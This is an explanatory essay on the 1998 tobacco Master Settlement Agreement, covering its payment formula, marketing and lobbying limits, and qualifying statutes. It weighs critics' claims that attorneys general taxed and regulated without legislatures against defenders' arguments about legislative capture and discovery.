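# Regulation through litigation: the tobacco settlement debate and what it means for AI policy

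## What did the 1998 tobacco settlement do, and why is it called regulation through litigation?

On November 23, 1998, officials from 46 US states and the country's largest cigarette companies agreed to end the states' lawsuits over the cost of treating sick smokers. Their contract, the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA), required the companies to pay the states about $206 billion over the first 25 years and accept permanent limits on their advertising, marketing and lobbying. The payments work much like a cigarette tax and the limits work much like regulations, yet no state legislature ratified the deal. Economists and lawyers have argued about it ever since, and the debate is topical again because state attorneys general now sue and negotiate with AI companies.

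The states' approach is usually called regulation through litigation, which means using lawsuits, and especially settlements, to impose general rules on an industry's future conduct. *Bootleggers, Baptists & Televangelists* (Yandle, Rotondi and colleagues, 2008), an article hostile to the practice, defines it more narrowly as forward-looking constraints that regulators win in settlements by threatening companies with catastrophic losses. The broader definition doesn't require a threat, so it leaves open whether a company gave in to pressure or accepted a deal it liked.

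### Damages, settlements and court orders

A state attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can sue companies on the state's behalf. In most states voters elect the attorney general, who therefore does not answer to the governor. *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch, 2010), the most detailed economic critique of the MSA, reports that the attorney general and governor of Massachusetts disagreed over tobacco.

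An ordinary damages award compensates for past harm. If a trucking firm's driver negligently wrecks a shop, a court orders the firm to pay for the damage. The amount does not depend on how many trucks the firm runs next year, and a rival that had no part in the crash pays nothing. Courts can also order a defendant to stop unlawful conduct, but only after the plaintiff has shown that the conduct is unlawful.

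In a settlement, the plaintiff drops its claims in exchange for something, without either side having to prove its case. The cigarette companies denied all wrongdoing when they signed the MSA. Because a settlement is a contract, the two sides can agree to terms that a judge might never have ordered after a trial. If a judge enters those terms as a court order, they become a consent judgment (the tobacco documents use the older name, consent decree), and a company that breaks them violates a court order. The MSA required every state with a pending suit to bring the agreement and a standard consent decree before its own court by December 11, 1998 (Idaho Attorney General, *Master Settlement Agreement*, 2018).

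### From smokers' suits to state suits

Smokers had been suing cigarette companies since the 1950s and losing. The companies outspent them, and juries did not want to punish the sellers of a legal product for a risk that smokers had chosen to take, a defence lawyers call assumption of risk. Arguing against a settlement, Robert Levy of the libertarian Cato Institute told the Senate in August 1997 that the industry had not paid a dollar in damages for a smoking-related illness in four decades and thousands of claims (Levy 1997, *Response to Supplementary Questions on the Global Tobacco Settlement*). By then that record looked less secure, because leaked documents had shown that companies had known for more than thirty years that cigarettes were addictive and could cause cancer, and a jury had awarded one plaintiff $750,000 in August 1996.

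The new idea was for the states to sue, because they were plaintiffs that had never smoked. They had helped pay to treat many sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Yandle and colleagues describe the leading figures as Mississippi's attorney general, Michael Moore, and his law school classmate Richard Scruggs, who had grown rich from asbestos cases. Private lawyers like Scruggs supplied money and experience in return for a share of any winnings.

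The case was not easy to win, because a state had to show that the companies had done something wrong and that this had caused its costs. Without that requirement, Viscusi and Hersch point out, carmakers would owe money for every road accident. Some states changed the rules to help themselves. Florida passed a law in 1994 that removed the assumption-of-risk defence in Medicaid suits, even for cigarettes sold decades earlier. According to Levy, states could also rely on statistics about smokers as a group instead of tracing each patient's illness to smoking.

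Mississippi was the first state to sue the tobacco companies, in May 1994. Minnesota and West Virginia followed later that year, Florida and Massachusetts in 1995, thirteen more states in 1996, and another twenty in the first half of 1997. Viscusi and Hersch date the Mississippi suit to 1995, but this appears to be a mistake, because the case they cite has the docket number 94-1429 and the court paper they quote, dated August 1995, came after the suit began.

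### The deal that needed Congress

In June 1997 the companies and a group of attorneys general made the first attempt at a national settlement, a proposal worth $368.5 billion over 25 years. Viscusi (1998), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, calculated that this equaled an extra tax of 62 cents a pack, on top of the 56 cents that smokers already paid in state and federal taxes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would gain broad authority over cigarettes. In return, the companies would be free of the state suits, class actions (single suits on behalf of many people) and punitive damages.

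A contract between the states and the companies could end the states' own claims, but it could not give a federal agency new powers or take away a private smoker's right to join a class action. So the bargain went to Congress as proposed legislation. The proposed charge then rose, with President Clinton and Senator Edward Kennedy backing $1.50 a pack, and later drafts dropped the legal protections that had attracted the companies. The companies withdrew their support, and the bill died in 1998.

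Four states made their own deals, for a total of $36.8 billion. Mississippi ($3.6 billion) and Florida ($11.3 billion) settled while the national plan was still pending, followed by Texas ($15.3 billion) and Minnesota ($6.6 billion). Mississippi settled just before its trial for more than it had asked for in damages, which surprised the defense lawyers. Minnesota settled during its trial. No state's trial reached a verdict, so no court decided whether the companies owed the states anything.

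The other 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories then signed the MSA, according to *Master Settlement Agreement* by Truth Initiative, the anti-smoking foundation that the agreement created. The new deal included only what the parties could do without Congress, so it didn't give the FDA authority over tobacco, which came only with a federal law in 2009, or protect the companies from private smokers' suits. It was also much cheaper than the 1997 plan.

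### New rules for the industry

The MSA bans any marketing aimed at people under 18. It also bans cartoons in cigarette advertising, including Joe Camel, the Camel mascot, which R.J. Reynolds had already retired. The companies had 150 days to take down their billboards and their advertisements on buses and trains. Where they had leased a billboard, the state could use it for anti-smoking messages at the company's expense until the lease ran out. They could no longer pay to have cigarettes appear in films or sell clothing with brand names on it, and they could hand out free samples only in adults-only places. Each company could sponsor one event a year under a brand name, but never a football game and generally not a concert.

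Other terms covered the industry's political and scientific activity. Viscusi and Hersch mention that the agreement closed the two main trade associations, the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research. It also closed a third body, the Center for Indoor Air Research. The companies promised not to work together to suppress research and to publish internal documents on searchable websites.

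The limits on lobbying are narrower than they sound in most summaries. Companies may not oppose eight listed kinds of state or local proposals, such as restrictions on vending machines and candy cigarettes. They may still fight any tobacco tax, and they may challenge a listed measure in court once it becomes law. They may not ask Congress to override the settlement.

The opening recitals of the MSA describe the states as seeking court orders as well as money, in order to reduce youth smoking, and Yandle and colleagues report that Moore insisted on demands of this kind from the start. Viscusi and Hersch therefore go too far when they write that the restrictions were not the subject of the litigation. However, no court had found that the states were entitled to the restrictions.

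A legislature would have had trouble enacting some of these terms, because the First Amendment protects lobbying and, to a lesser degree, advertising. The companies acknowledged in the MSA that some provisions might otherwise be open to constitutional challenges, and they gave up the right to bring them. The agreement left state and local governments free to pass stricter rules.

### Why the payments look like a tax

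The annual payments started at $4.5 billion in 2000, rose to $8 billion by 2004 and reached $9 billion in 2018, where they stay "in perpetuity", before adjustment for inflation. Each of the four big companies (Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard) pays according to its share of the group's cigarette shipments in the previous year. The total then moves with the number of cigarettes that the four ship. When shipments are below the baseline of about 476 billion cigarettes, the formula is:

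payment = base amount × [1 − 0.98 × (1 − actual shipments ÷ baseline shipments)]

If shipments fall by a quarter, the payment falls by 24.5 percent, though the companies give back part of that saving if their profits have grown enough. The baseline is about 23.8 billion packs, so a payment of $8 billion is roughly 34 cents a pack. Viscusi and Hersch put the charge at 33 cents, or 40 cents including the four separate state settlements, and expect smokers to pay most of it through higher prices.

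Unlike the haulage firm, a cigarette company that sold billions of packs in the 1970s and then left the business would owe nothing, because a company with no sales in one year has no payment to make in the next. A company that signed up in 2005 with no sales history would pay on every pack. Viscusi and Hersch conclude that past sales have no effect on the charge, which is true of the big companies' annual payments. The exception is small companies that joined within 60 days. They pay only on sales above roughly their 1997 or 1998 market share, so higher past sales reduce what they pay now, the opposite of how damages work.

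Each state's share of the money was also only loosely related to the harm it had suffered. By Viscusi and Hersch's estimates, New York had about 15 percent of the 46 states' smoking-related medical costs and California had under 9 percent, yet each received 13 percent of the money. Alabama had refused to sue and a court had dismissed Iowa's case, but both states got a share. The settlement did not restrict how the states could spend the money.

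Formally, each payment under the agreement settles the states' claims for that year and earlier ones, and is not a tax. This makes some sense, since the states also gave up future claims for the health costs of smoking, and the companies could be seen as paying every year because people keep falling ill every year. But Viscusi and Hersch observe that a company that invented a harmless cigarette would still owe the same amount per pack, which is hard to explain as compensation.

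### Qualifying statutes

A cigarette company that stayed out of the settlement could undercut the companies that signed, and the attorneys general could not bind it to the terms. They needed state legislatures to act, so the parties attached a model law to the agreement. This law, called a qualifying statute, imposes a comparable charge on companies that did not sign.

Under the model law, a company that sells cigarettes in the state must either join the MSA and pay like the others or put money into an escrow account, a fund that a bank holds in reserve. The deposit was about 19 cents a pack in 1999 and rose in steps to about 38 cents from 2007, before adjusting for inflation. If the state later wins a claim against the company, the money comes out of the account. The company collects the interest and gets back whatever is left after 25 years, though that is a long time to go without the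 money. The model law doesn't require the company to show first that it did nothing wrong, although Viscusi and Hersch suggest that it does. A company that knowingly fails to make its deposits for a second time can lose the right to sell cigarettes in the state for up to two years.

No state had to pass the law, but a state that refused could lose settlement money. If the participating companies' combined market share fell seven percentage points below its 1997 level, that year's payments would be cut by 15 percent, or 3 percent for each point after the first two, provided that a firm of economists found the settlement was a significant cause of the drop. States that have a qualifying statute and enforce it diligently are exempt, and their part of the cut moves to the other states. In a bad enough year, a state without a statute could lose its whole payment. A state that passed the model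 law and then saw a court strike it down would keep at least 35 percent of its payment.

The North Dakota Legislature's *Bill/Resolution No. HB 1153* (1999) records a hearing on January 13, 1999, at which a state representative asked about the guaranteed 35 percent. Attorney General Heidi Heitkamp, who supported the bill, answered that payments would fall that far only if the companies lost a tremendous amount of their market. The companies had also promised to support the model law, as long as nobody changed it.

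Normally a state legislature votes on taxes, and agencies write rules under powers the legislature has given them, after the public has had a chance to comment. In the tobacco case, a small group of attorneys general and company lawyers negotiated in private what the companies would pay and which rules they would follow, and courts approved the terms. Legislatures voted afterwards on a text the parties had already written, and their states stood to lose money if they rejected it. This raises the question of whether only a legislature has the right to tax and regulate an industry, or whether an elected attorney general with a strong enough lawsuit does too.

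## Why do Viscusi, Morriss and other critics call the settlement illegitimate?

The critics answer that only a legislature has that right. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued this in his book *Smoke-Filled Rooms* (2002), as did the law professor Andrew Morriss and the economist Bruce Yandle in several works on regulation by litigation. The critics object that the attorneys general had no authority to impose such terms, that they and their hired lawyers were acting in their own interest, that the people who would pay had no part in the talks, and that the result is hard to undo. Several of these writers also want smaller government and think smoking is nobody's business but the smoker's, but someone who wants much higher cigarette taxes could accept all four objections.

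### Who may tax and regulate?

The settlement skipped the legislative vote and the public comment that taxes and regulations normally require. Viscusi and Hersch add that a major rule would also have gone through an analysis of its likely effects, including costs and benefits, and an internal government review. Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak (2008), in *Regulation by Litigation*, point out that no state constitution lets an attorney general impose taxes. They also think judges look less closely at settlements than at contested cases, because both sides want approval and nobody in court argues against it.

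Alabama stayed out of the litigation partly for this reason. William Pryor, then the state's deputy attorney general, advised against suing. He argued that the legal theories were weak and that winning with them could damage Alabama law in general. He also thought the state would struggle to prove that smoking had cost it anything overall. He objected that a suit would raise tobacco taxes without a vote of the legislature, which he believed should decide.

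Pryor later acted on this principle as attorney general, asking the Alabama legislature for a tobacco tax that he believed was the largest tax increase in the state's history. The House passed it, but it died in the Senate. Pryor told this story at a June 1999 conference sponsored by the US Chamber of Commerce and two conservative groups, transcribed in the Manhattan Institute's *Regulation By Litigation* (1999). He thought many legislators wanted the money but not the blame for higher prices. Alabama's smokers ended up paying higher prices anyway because of the settlement.

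In Mississippi, Governor Kirk Fordice disputed the attorney general's authority. State law had put the governor in charge of Medicaid, and Fordice asked the state supreme court to stop Attorney General Michael Moore's suit. Michael Wallace, who argued the case for Philip Morris, told the conference that the court voted 6 to 1 to postpone the question until after a trial. The companies settled before the trial began, so the court never decided it.

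Defenders reply that most attorneys general are elected too. Richard Scruggs, the trial lawyer who worked with Moore, told the conference that in most southern states the attorney general is independent and answers to the voters. Eliot Spitzer, then attorney general of New York, said he would be unlikely to consult the legislature before suing, because that would mix politics with law. But winning an election does not give an official every power of government, just as an elected sheriff cannot set the income tax.

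A better reply is that legislatures did vote. They passed the qualifying statutes and decided how to spend the money, which Viscusi and Hersch accept as normal government practice. Yandle and colleagues answer that the vote on the statutes was "no choice at all", since smokers in every state would pay higher prices whether or not their state took the money. That overstates the pressure, because a state without a statute risked its payments only if the companies lost enough of the market. Still, nobody had asked the legislatures whether they wanted the charge.

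Most states do not seem to have minded the cigarette tax that the settlements in effect imposed. Viscusi and Hersch report that all but five states raised their own cigarette taxes between 1998 and 2008, twenty of them by a dollar or more a pack, while the settlements had added only about 40 cents. This makes it hard to argue that the attorneys general forced a cigarette tax on unwilling legislatures across the country, although the settlement may have made later increases easier to pass.

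### The challenges in court

Opponents also argued that the settlement was illegal. In 2008, Yandle and colleagues listed nine lawsuits, which had produced mixed results by then. A later ruling, in *S&M Brands v. Caldwell*, addressed most of the arguments. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, brought the case against Louisiana's attorney general on behalf of a small cigarette company, a tobacco shop owner and a smoker, according to Legal Newsline's *Tobacco settlement survives another challenge appeal coming*.

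Their main constitutional argument relied on the Compact Clause, which forbids states to make agreements with each other without Congress's consent. In August 2010 a federal appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Davis (2010), rejected this argument along with claims about free speech, due process, interstate commerce and antitrust law. Reason's *Constitutional Challenge to State-Backed Tobacco Cartel Rejected* explains that the court held Congress's consent unnecessary because the agreement increased the states' bargaining power over cigarette companies without changing the balance of power between the states and the federal government.

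Critics also argued that the settlement violated antitrust law by letting the big companies act as a cartel, a group of firms that cooperate to keep prices high. Federal antitrust law normally exempts the states' own policies. In *Amicus Brief in Fifth Circuit Tobacco Master Settlement Case*, Wright (2010) described a brief in which he and other professors urged the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to the settlement and rule that the exemption does not cover a cartel that many states created together. The Court declined to hear the case in March 2011, which left the Fifth Circuit's ruling in place without endorsing it (SCOTUSblog, *S&M Brands, Inc. v. Caldwell*).

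The challengers lost on federal law, but that does not refute Viscusi. His main complaint is that private talks are a bad way to make tax policy, which can be true even if the settlement was legal.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and televangelists

The objection about self-interest comes from public choice theory, the economic study of politics that assumes officials and interest groups pursue their own interests. In 1983 Yandle used the theory to explain why some places ban Sunday alcohol sales even though most of their voters don't object to drinking.

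Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day, so they can buy on Saturday and sell at a higher price on Sunday. No politician can campaign for higher bootlegging profits, but one can take the bootleggers' money and repeat the Baptists' arguments. Once the law passes, the Baptists watch for shops that break it, which protects the bootleggers' trade. The two groups never have to meet. Their alliance has limits, because bootleggers would oppose a ban on drinking itself.

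In the tobacco version, the cigarette companies are the bootleggers and the health campaigners are the Baptists. Morriss (2008), in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Televangelists*, gives the example of the ban on television and radio advertising for cigarettes, which began in 1971. Campaigners disliked the advertisements, but the companies also gained from the ban. They had spent $200 million on broadcast advertising in 1969, largely to take customers from one another. The ban also ended the free airtime stations had been giving anti-smoking messages, and it removed the quickest way for a new brand to become known. Cigarette consumption per person had been falling, but by 1973 it was back at its 1967 level.

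Yandle and colleagues added a third character in 2008, the televangelist, a television preacher who sounds devout and gets rich. They cast the attorneys general and the trial lawyers in this role. Both groups talked like health campaigners, but the lawyers wanted fees and the attorneys general wanted higher office, which made them easier for the companies to deal with. The attorneys general and trial lawyers agreed to the 1997 plan, which health groups fought because it would have protected the companies from lawsuits. They also agreed to payments that depended on future cigarette sales.

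The evidence about motives is mixed. Many of the attorneys general ran for other offices, and Christine Gregoire of Washington, who led the negotiations, became governor. But legislators are ambitious too, and an attorney general who hopes to become governor has a good reason to do what voters want. The article also reports that by 2007 the three most important private law firms in the state suits no longer sued tobacco companies, but this proves little because lawyers usually move on when a case ends.

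The lawyers' fees are better evidence. Arbitrators awarded the private lawyers $1.43 billion in Mississippi, $3.43 billion in Florida and $3.3 billion in Texas, or about 40, 30 and 22 percent of those states' settlements. (Viscusi and Hersch give lower percentages, which do not fit their own totals.) Lawyers in other states received much less, such as $111 million in Missouri. In his 2002 essay *Smoked Out*, Viscusi put the total for 21 states at $11 billion and complained that many attorneys general had given the work to political friends without competitive bidding.

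In Texas, Attorney General Dan Morales supported his friend Marc Murr's claim to 3 percent of the state's settlement, or about $520 million. Morales's successor, John Cornyn, told the Manhattan Institute conference that Murr had relied on backdated contracts. Murr dropped the claim. He and Morales later pleaded guilty to mail fraud, and a court sentenced Morales to four years in prison.

Scruggs defended the fees at the same conference. He said that the lawyers had taken all the financial risk, and that the states lost nothing because the companies paid the lawyers separately. Scott Harshbarger, who had sued on behalf of Massachusetts, recalled that very few firms wanted the work in 1995, when nobody had ever won money from the industry.

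The law professor John Langbein replied that money the companies paid to lawyers was money they could have paid to the public. Langbein is more convincing here, because a company deciding whether to settle cares about the total cost, not who receives it. Even Spitzer said he would never have signed such fee agreements. The argument about risk is stronger, but it applies best to the first few states, because twenty states sued in the first half of 1997, when settlement talks were already under way.

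Yandle and colleagues would still allow these lawsuits, but they want governments to publish proposed settlements, let outsiders comment, and make the parties respond, as agencies must when they write rules. Legislatures should hold hearings, and independent analysts should have time to study the terms before a judge approves them. All the money should go to the legislature to spend. Outside lawyers should compete for the work under public contracts, and legislators should vote on their fees. They would also have courts and legislatures reject any terms that keep new companies out of the market.

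Part of this would have changed little in the tobacco case, because the states could already spend the money as they liked. The authors argue that officials should have had to admit that they could. Health groups would then have opposed the deal more strongly or fought harder for limits on the spending. Texas adopted a version of the rule on fees in 1999. According to Cornyn, the state's attorney general now needs approval from the legislature and the governor to hire outside lawyers for a suit.

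### Who was missing from the talks?

Smokers pay most of the settlement charge, but nobody represented them or future cigarette companies. The biggest existing companies took part, and the qualifying statutes protected them from cheaper rivals. Morriss argues in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *New book says lawsuits cutting voters out of public policy decisions* that the courts should have heard from smokers and health groups before approving the deal.

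Scruggs agreed that smokers would pay and thought this was fair, because the three-quarters of Americans who do not smoke had been helping to pay smokers' hospital bills. That is a good reason to tax cigarettes, but not to deny smokers a say.

The charge on new companies makes no sense as damages but is normal as a tax, because a cigarette tax applies to every pack, whoever makes it. Morriss and colleagues themselves write that a good regulation should apply to everyone equally, and legislatures extended the charge to companies outside the settlement by passing the qualifying statutes. The objection to charging newcomers therefore depends largely on the earlier complaint that legislatures had no real choice.

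There is also some data on whether the deal reduced competition. Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four companies of equal size score 2,500. Viscusi and Hersch calculate that the cigarette market's score barely changed, from 3,327 in 1998 to 3,336 in 2005, even though R.J. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson, the second and third largest companies, merged in 2004. If those two count as one company throughout, the score falls from 4,066 in 1997 to 3,336 in 2005.

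For several years newcomers could avoid most of the charge, so these figures do not prove that it was harmless. Under the original model law, a company that sold cigarettes only in a state with 2 percent of the settlement money could get back 98 percent of its deposit. Yandle and colleagues report that 27 states had closed this loophole by April 2004, so the data mostly cover the period before the charge worked properly.

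A cartel can also raise prices without changing anyone's market share. Cigarette prices jumped 45 cents a pack when the companies signed the agreement, and the wholesale price rose from about $1.00 before the 1998 increases to $2.25 three years later. The settlement charge of about 40 cents explains only a third of that rise. Other costs, such as private lawsuits, may explain some of the rest, but the prices are still better evidence for the critics than the market shares are.

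### A charge that is hard to remove

Viscusi and Hersch object that deals of this kind can raise taxes and tighten rules but never lower or loosen them. A legislature can reverse a tax increase the next year, but the settlement payments have no end date, and a legislature cannot rewrite the contract by itself. A state could in theory have offset the charge by cutting its own cigarette tax, but Virginia's was only 2.5 cents a pack in 1998, so it had little to cut. Supporters of the advertising limits may see permanence as an advantage, since the companies cannot lobby a later legislature to remove the limits.

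The payments also gave the states a reason to keep the cigarette companies in business. Many states wanted their money sooner, so they sold bonds to be repaid from future settlement payments. By 2005 they had raised $16 billion this way. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion in *Price v. Philip Morris*, a class action about "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond, a guarantee that it could pay if it lost. This put its next payment to the states in doubt, and the value of the tobacco bonds fell 20 percent. California cancelled a bond sale. New York went ahead with its $4.2 billion sale only after promising to cover any shortfall from general state revenue. The Illinois Supreme Court later overturned the verdict.

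Selling bonds should have made states less dependent on the companies, because investors take on the risk that the payments will stop. New York's promise put that risk back on the state.

Florida went further to protect the industry. After a jury there awarded $145 billion against cigarette companies in 2000, the legislature capped the bond a company must post to appeal a class action at the lesser of $100 million or 10 percent of its net worth. Yandle and colleagues note that the same legislature had changed the law a few years earlier to help the state sue these companies.

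Ordinary cigarette taxes also give states an interest in cigarette sales, and settlement money made up less than 1 percent of revenue in every state but Mississippi in 2003. But states collect cigarette taxes whichever company makes the sale, while most of the settlement money came from a few large companies. Most states kept raising cigarette taxes, so the conflict of interest seems to have affected how they treated those companies more than how they treated smoking.

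### Did smoking cost the states anything?

Viscusi also argues that the states had no losses to recover. Smokers need more medical care, but they die earlier, so they collect less in pensions and spend less time in nursing homes. He estimates what each pack costs other people nationwide, in 1995 dollars, discounting future amounts by 3 percent a year.

| Item | Cost per pack |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $0.58 |
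| Sick leave | $0.01 |
| Life insurance | $0.14 |
| Nursing homes | −$0.24 |
| Pensions | −$1.26 |
| Fires | $0.02 |
| Lost taxes on earnings | $0.43 |
| **Total** | **−$0.32** |

On these figures, each pack saves other people 32 cents before cigarette taxes. With the taxes, the benefit is 88 cents, according to Pierre Lemieux's admiring review of *Smoke-Filled Rooms* for the Independent Institute. The result depends on the savings from early death, because without the pension and nursing home items each pack costs other people $1.18. The national total also differs from what any one state saved. For Mississippi's own budget, Viscusi found a saving of only 4 cents a pack, plus 18 cents in state tax.

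Mississippi's lawyers attacked this reasoning in August 1995, before the companies had used it. They called a credit for early deaths "utterly repugnant to a civilized society" and compared it to robbing the graves of smokers. They argued that a company that kills people by wrongdoing should not pay less because the dead no longer collect pensions, an objection that holds whether or not the sums are right. Viscusi answers that the states were suing over their own budgets, not smokers' deaths, so they should count savings as well as costs. Both positions are reasonable, and because the cases settled, no court had to choose between them.

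Viscusi has often been an expert witness for the cigarette industry. He says that the industry did not fund his 1995 study or know about it, and that, as far as he knows, nobody has presented it in testimony for the industry. This connection is a good reason to check his estimates, but it has little bearing on whether a legislature should have voted on the charge.

That question does not depend on his estimates. If smoking saved the states money, their claim for damages was weak, whoever negotiated the settlement. If it cost them billions, they deserved compensation, but that alone would not entitle attorneys general to set a permanent charge on future sales or write advertising rules. Pryor made both arguments when he advised Alabama. Better evidence of the state's losses would have answered his doubts about proving harm, but he could still have argued that the legislature should decide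 the tax.

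## Can litigation be justified when legislatures fail to act?

Pryor thought the legislature should decide on a tobacco tax. Defenders of the state suits answer that the cigarette companies had too much influence over legislatures for that to work, a problem known as legislative capture. In their view, the suits corrected this political failure. They add that judges are harder to lobby than politicians, and that discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over documents, can bring out facts that legislators lack.

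Robert Reich, formerly President Clinton's labor secretary, wrote in 1999 that regulating through lawsuits might be better than not regulating at all, because politicians depended on industry for campaign money. The law professor Patrick Luff later developed this argument at length in *Regulating Tobacco Through Litigation*. He thinks critics should compare the courts with the real alternatives, which are Congress, the agencies and the market, instead of with an ideal system. The market would not have solved the problem, because the companies had good reason to hide the dangers of smoking and did not pay for the illness it caused.

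Luff cites an estimate that smoking costs the United States $193 billion a year in medical care and lost work. Unlike Viscusi's figures, this estimate includes smokers' own lost earnings and leaves out the savings from early deaths. Luff estimates that the lawsuits made the industry pay only about a twentieth of this cost.

### Congress and the cigarette companies

Elhauge (1991) explains in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review* why small groups often beat large ones in politics. Most members of a large group gain little from any one law, so they leave the work to others. A few companies with a lot at stake can make sure that each of them contributes. The cigarette industry fits this description well because it had few companies, and the growers lived in a few districts whose representatives often controlled important committees.

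In 1964, after the surgeon general reported that smoking caused lung cancer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed warnings that cigarettes could kill. A House committee chairman asked it to wait. In 1965, Congress passed a law requiring packs to carry the words "Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The law did not require a warning in advertisements, and it stopped the FTC and the states from requiring stronger ones on packs. It also helped the companies in court, because they could now argue that smokers had been warned.

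Congress also left cigarettes out of the main federal laws on packaging (1966), controlled drugs (1970), consumer product safety (1972) and toxic substances (1976). Berman's *Smoking Out the Impact of Tobacco-Related Decisions on Public Health Law* takes this list from a 1999 article by Peter Jacobson and Kenneth Warner on litigation and tobacco policy. The government supported tobacco prices from 1938 to 2004, and Congress then approved a decade of payments to growers. Berman also quotes the historian Allan Brandt, who concluded that attempts to regulate the industry had usually "ended in legislation that protected the industry from regulation".

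This is strong evidence of capture, but most of it is from the 1960s and 1970s. Luff himself says the industry's power began to decline when Congress required tougher warnings in 1984, ten years before Mississippi sued.

The evidence from the 1990s is more mixed. A 1992 law, the Synar Amendment, required states to enforce their bans on selling cigarettes to minors or lose up to 40 percent of certain federal grants. Nineteen states fell short, but none lost any money, which Luff attributes partly to industry lobbying. In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given it that authority.

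### Were the courts more independent?

Luff (2013) argues in *Captured Legislatures and Public-Interested Courts* that judges may carry out the majority's wishes better than a captured legislature does, because federal judges serve for life and Congress cannot cut their pay. Lawsuits also let both sides present their evidence.

However, nearly all the tobacco suits were in state courts, and many states elect their judges. The plaintiffs could also choose where to sue. According to Derthick (2001), in *Federalism and the Politics of Tobacco*, a poll Scruggs commissioned in four Mississippi counties showed that a jury would probably reject the state's case. He asked the pollster to leave out people who disliked all lawsuits, and got the same result. He and Moore then filed in a chancery court, where a judge decides without a jury. In spring 1997 the judge sided with Mississippi against reasoning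 like Viscusi's, barring the companies from arguing that tobacco taxes or early deaths had saved the state money.

The Florida law that removed the companies' main defense is even harder to explain as industry capture. Derthick reports that a plaintiffs' lawyer drafted it, supporters attached it to an obscure bill in the last week of the session, and it passed without debate. A small group with a lot of money at stake got the law it wanted with almost no public scrutiny, which is what defenders of the suits accuse the tobacco industry of doing.

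Some judges rejected the states' claims. An Indiana judge dismissed that state's suit in July 1998 because the harm to the state was too indirect, and an Idaho judge dismissed another in September. Washington lost its claim for Medicaid costs before trial. Derthick thinks these rulings help explain why the 46 states could agree on a deal. Most had a weak case or none, so they had little to lose by settling.

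Luff counts the private negotiations as an advantage because there was no decision-maker for the industry to capture. This is the weakest part of his case, since the industry was one of the two parties writing the terms. Judges' independence is a good reason to trust their rulings, but no judge decided what the settlement should contain.

Other scholars want judges to review laws more strictly when they seem to be the work of an interest group. Ferguson argues in *Contesting State Capture* that state constitutions already allow this. But stricter review can only strike down laws that an industry obtained, and the complaint about tobacco is mostly that legislatures regulated too little.

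### What the documents added

The argument from discovery is stronger. Wagner (2006), in *When All Else Fails*, argues that lawsuits are sometimes the only way to make products safer when manufacturers hide the information needed to judge their safety. Luff adds that lawyers working for a contingency fee have a strong reason to keep looking for that information, while agencies have limited budgets and many other things to investigate.

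Tobacco is a less clear example than it seems. The public did not need lawsuits to learn that smoking was dangerous, because the surgeon general had said so in 1964. Luff also concedes that the most damaging evidence about the companies came from two whistleblowers: Brown & Williamson's former head of research, and a paralegal who copied more than 4,000 pages at a law firm that worked for the company.

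Still, the suits made far more material public. Minnesota's settlement put the documents from its case online, which Viscusi and Hersch say made later suits cheaper because plaintiffs didn't have to obtain the same evidence again. In the federal government's own case, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had falsely denied the health effects of smoking from at least 1953 to 2000. Berman quotes her finding that they had ignored "massive documentation" in their own files. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections.

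Reich had changed his mind about this kind of litigation by the time the federal suit began. Taylor's *Guns and Tobacco* reports that in a January 2000 essay on the government's tobacco suit and its plans to sue gunmakers, Reich wrote that he would rather have laws restricting cigarettes and handguns. He also warned that "no judge will ever scrutinize these theories" because the suits were meant to frighten the companies into settling, according to FreedomWorks' *Liberals See the Light on Lawsuit Abuse*.

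Reich was wrong about the federal tobacco suit. Judge Kessler heard the evidence and explained her decision, and an appeals court upheld part of it. But Reich's warning describes the state settlements well, because no state's case reached a verdict.

### Derthick's defense of the legislatures

Derthick, a political scientist, rejects the idea that legislatures had failed. She argues that policymaking between 1964 and 1994 followed constitutional principles more closely than the lawsuits did and was "not ineffective" at reducing smoking.

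In Derthick's account, the federal government published research on smoking, required warnings, and banned both smoking on airline flights and cigarette advertising on radio and television. State and local governments restricted where people could smoke. By 1995 there were 1,238 state laws on tobacco control, and 32 states restricted smoking in restaurants. Cigarette taxes ranged from 2.5 cents a pack in Virginia to 75 cents in Michigan. Derthick sees this variation as a benefit of letting states with different cultures make their own choices.

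She says that cigarette consumption and the adult smoking rate fell by about half between the mid-1960s and the early 1990s. This slightly overstates the fall in the smoking rate. Gallup polls cited by Luff put the rate at 40 to 45 percent until the early 1970s, and Derthick mentions that a quarter of adults still smoked, so the fall was nearer 40 percent. That is still a large drop, and it happened before any state had settled.

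Legislatures were still acting. Eleven states raised their cigarette taxes between 1995 and 1998. Derthick therefore thinks the suits happened because of the people who brought them. Trial lawyers had lost to the industry for years and wanted revenge. Anti-smoking activists wanted faster results, and some had been planning for such suits since the mid-1980s, when the law professor Richard Daynard argued that lawsuits could raise cigarette prices and force companies to release embarrassing documents.

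Luff replies that local victories were too scattered to change behavior much, but that is hard to reconcile with the fall in smoking. Luff also says that most of the local rules dealt with secondhand smoke or advertising and did nothing about who paid for smokers' illnesses. That is true, but many voters may not have wanted the companies to pay.

### Capture or a contented majority?

A legislature that does little to regulate an industry may be captured by it, or may be doing what voters want. Evidence of capture would be a specific measure that most voters supported, the industry opposed, and the legislature rejected or weakened.

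The polls Derthick cites show little demand for the lawsuits. In five polls from 1997, between 64 and 76 percent of respondents said that smokers were mainly to blame for their illnesses. That July, more than half disagreed that tobacco companies should reimburse states for treating poor smokers. In spring 1998, as the national deal was collapsing in Congress, only 28 percent wanted to force a settlement on the companies. Two of the attorneys general who had fought the industry hardest, in Minnesota and Massachusetts, ran for governor that year and lost.

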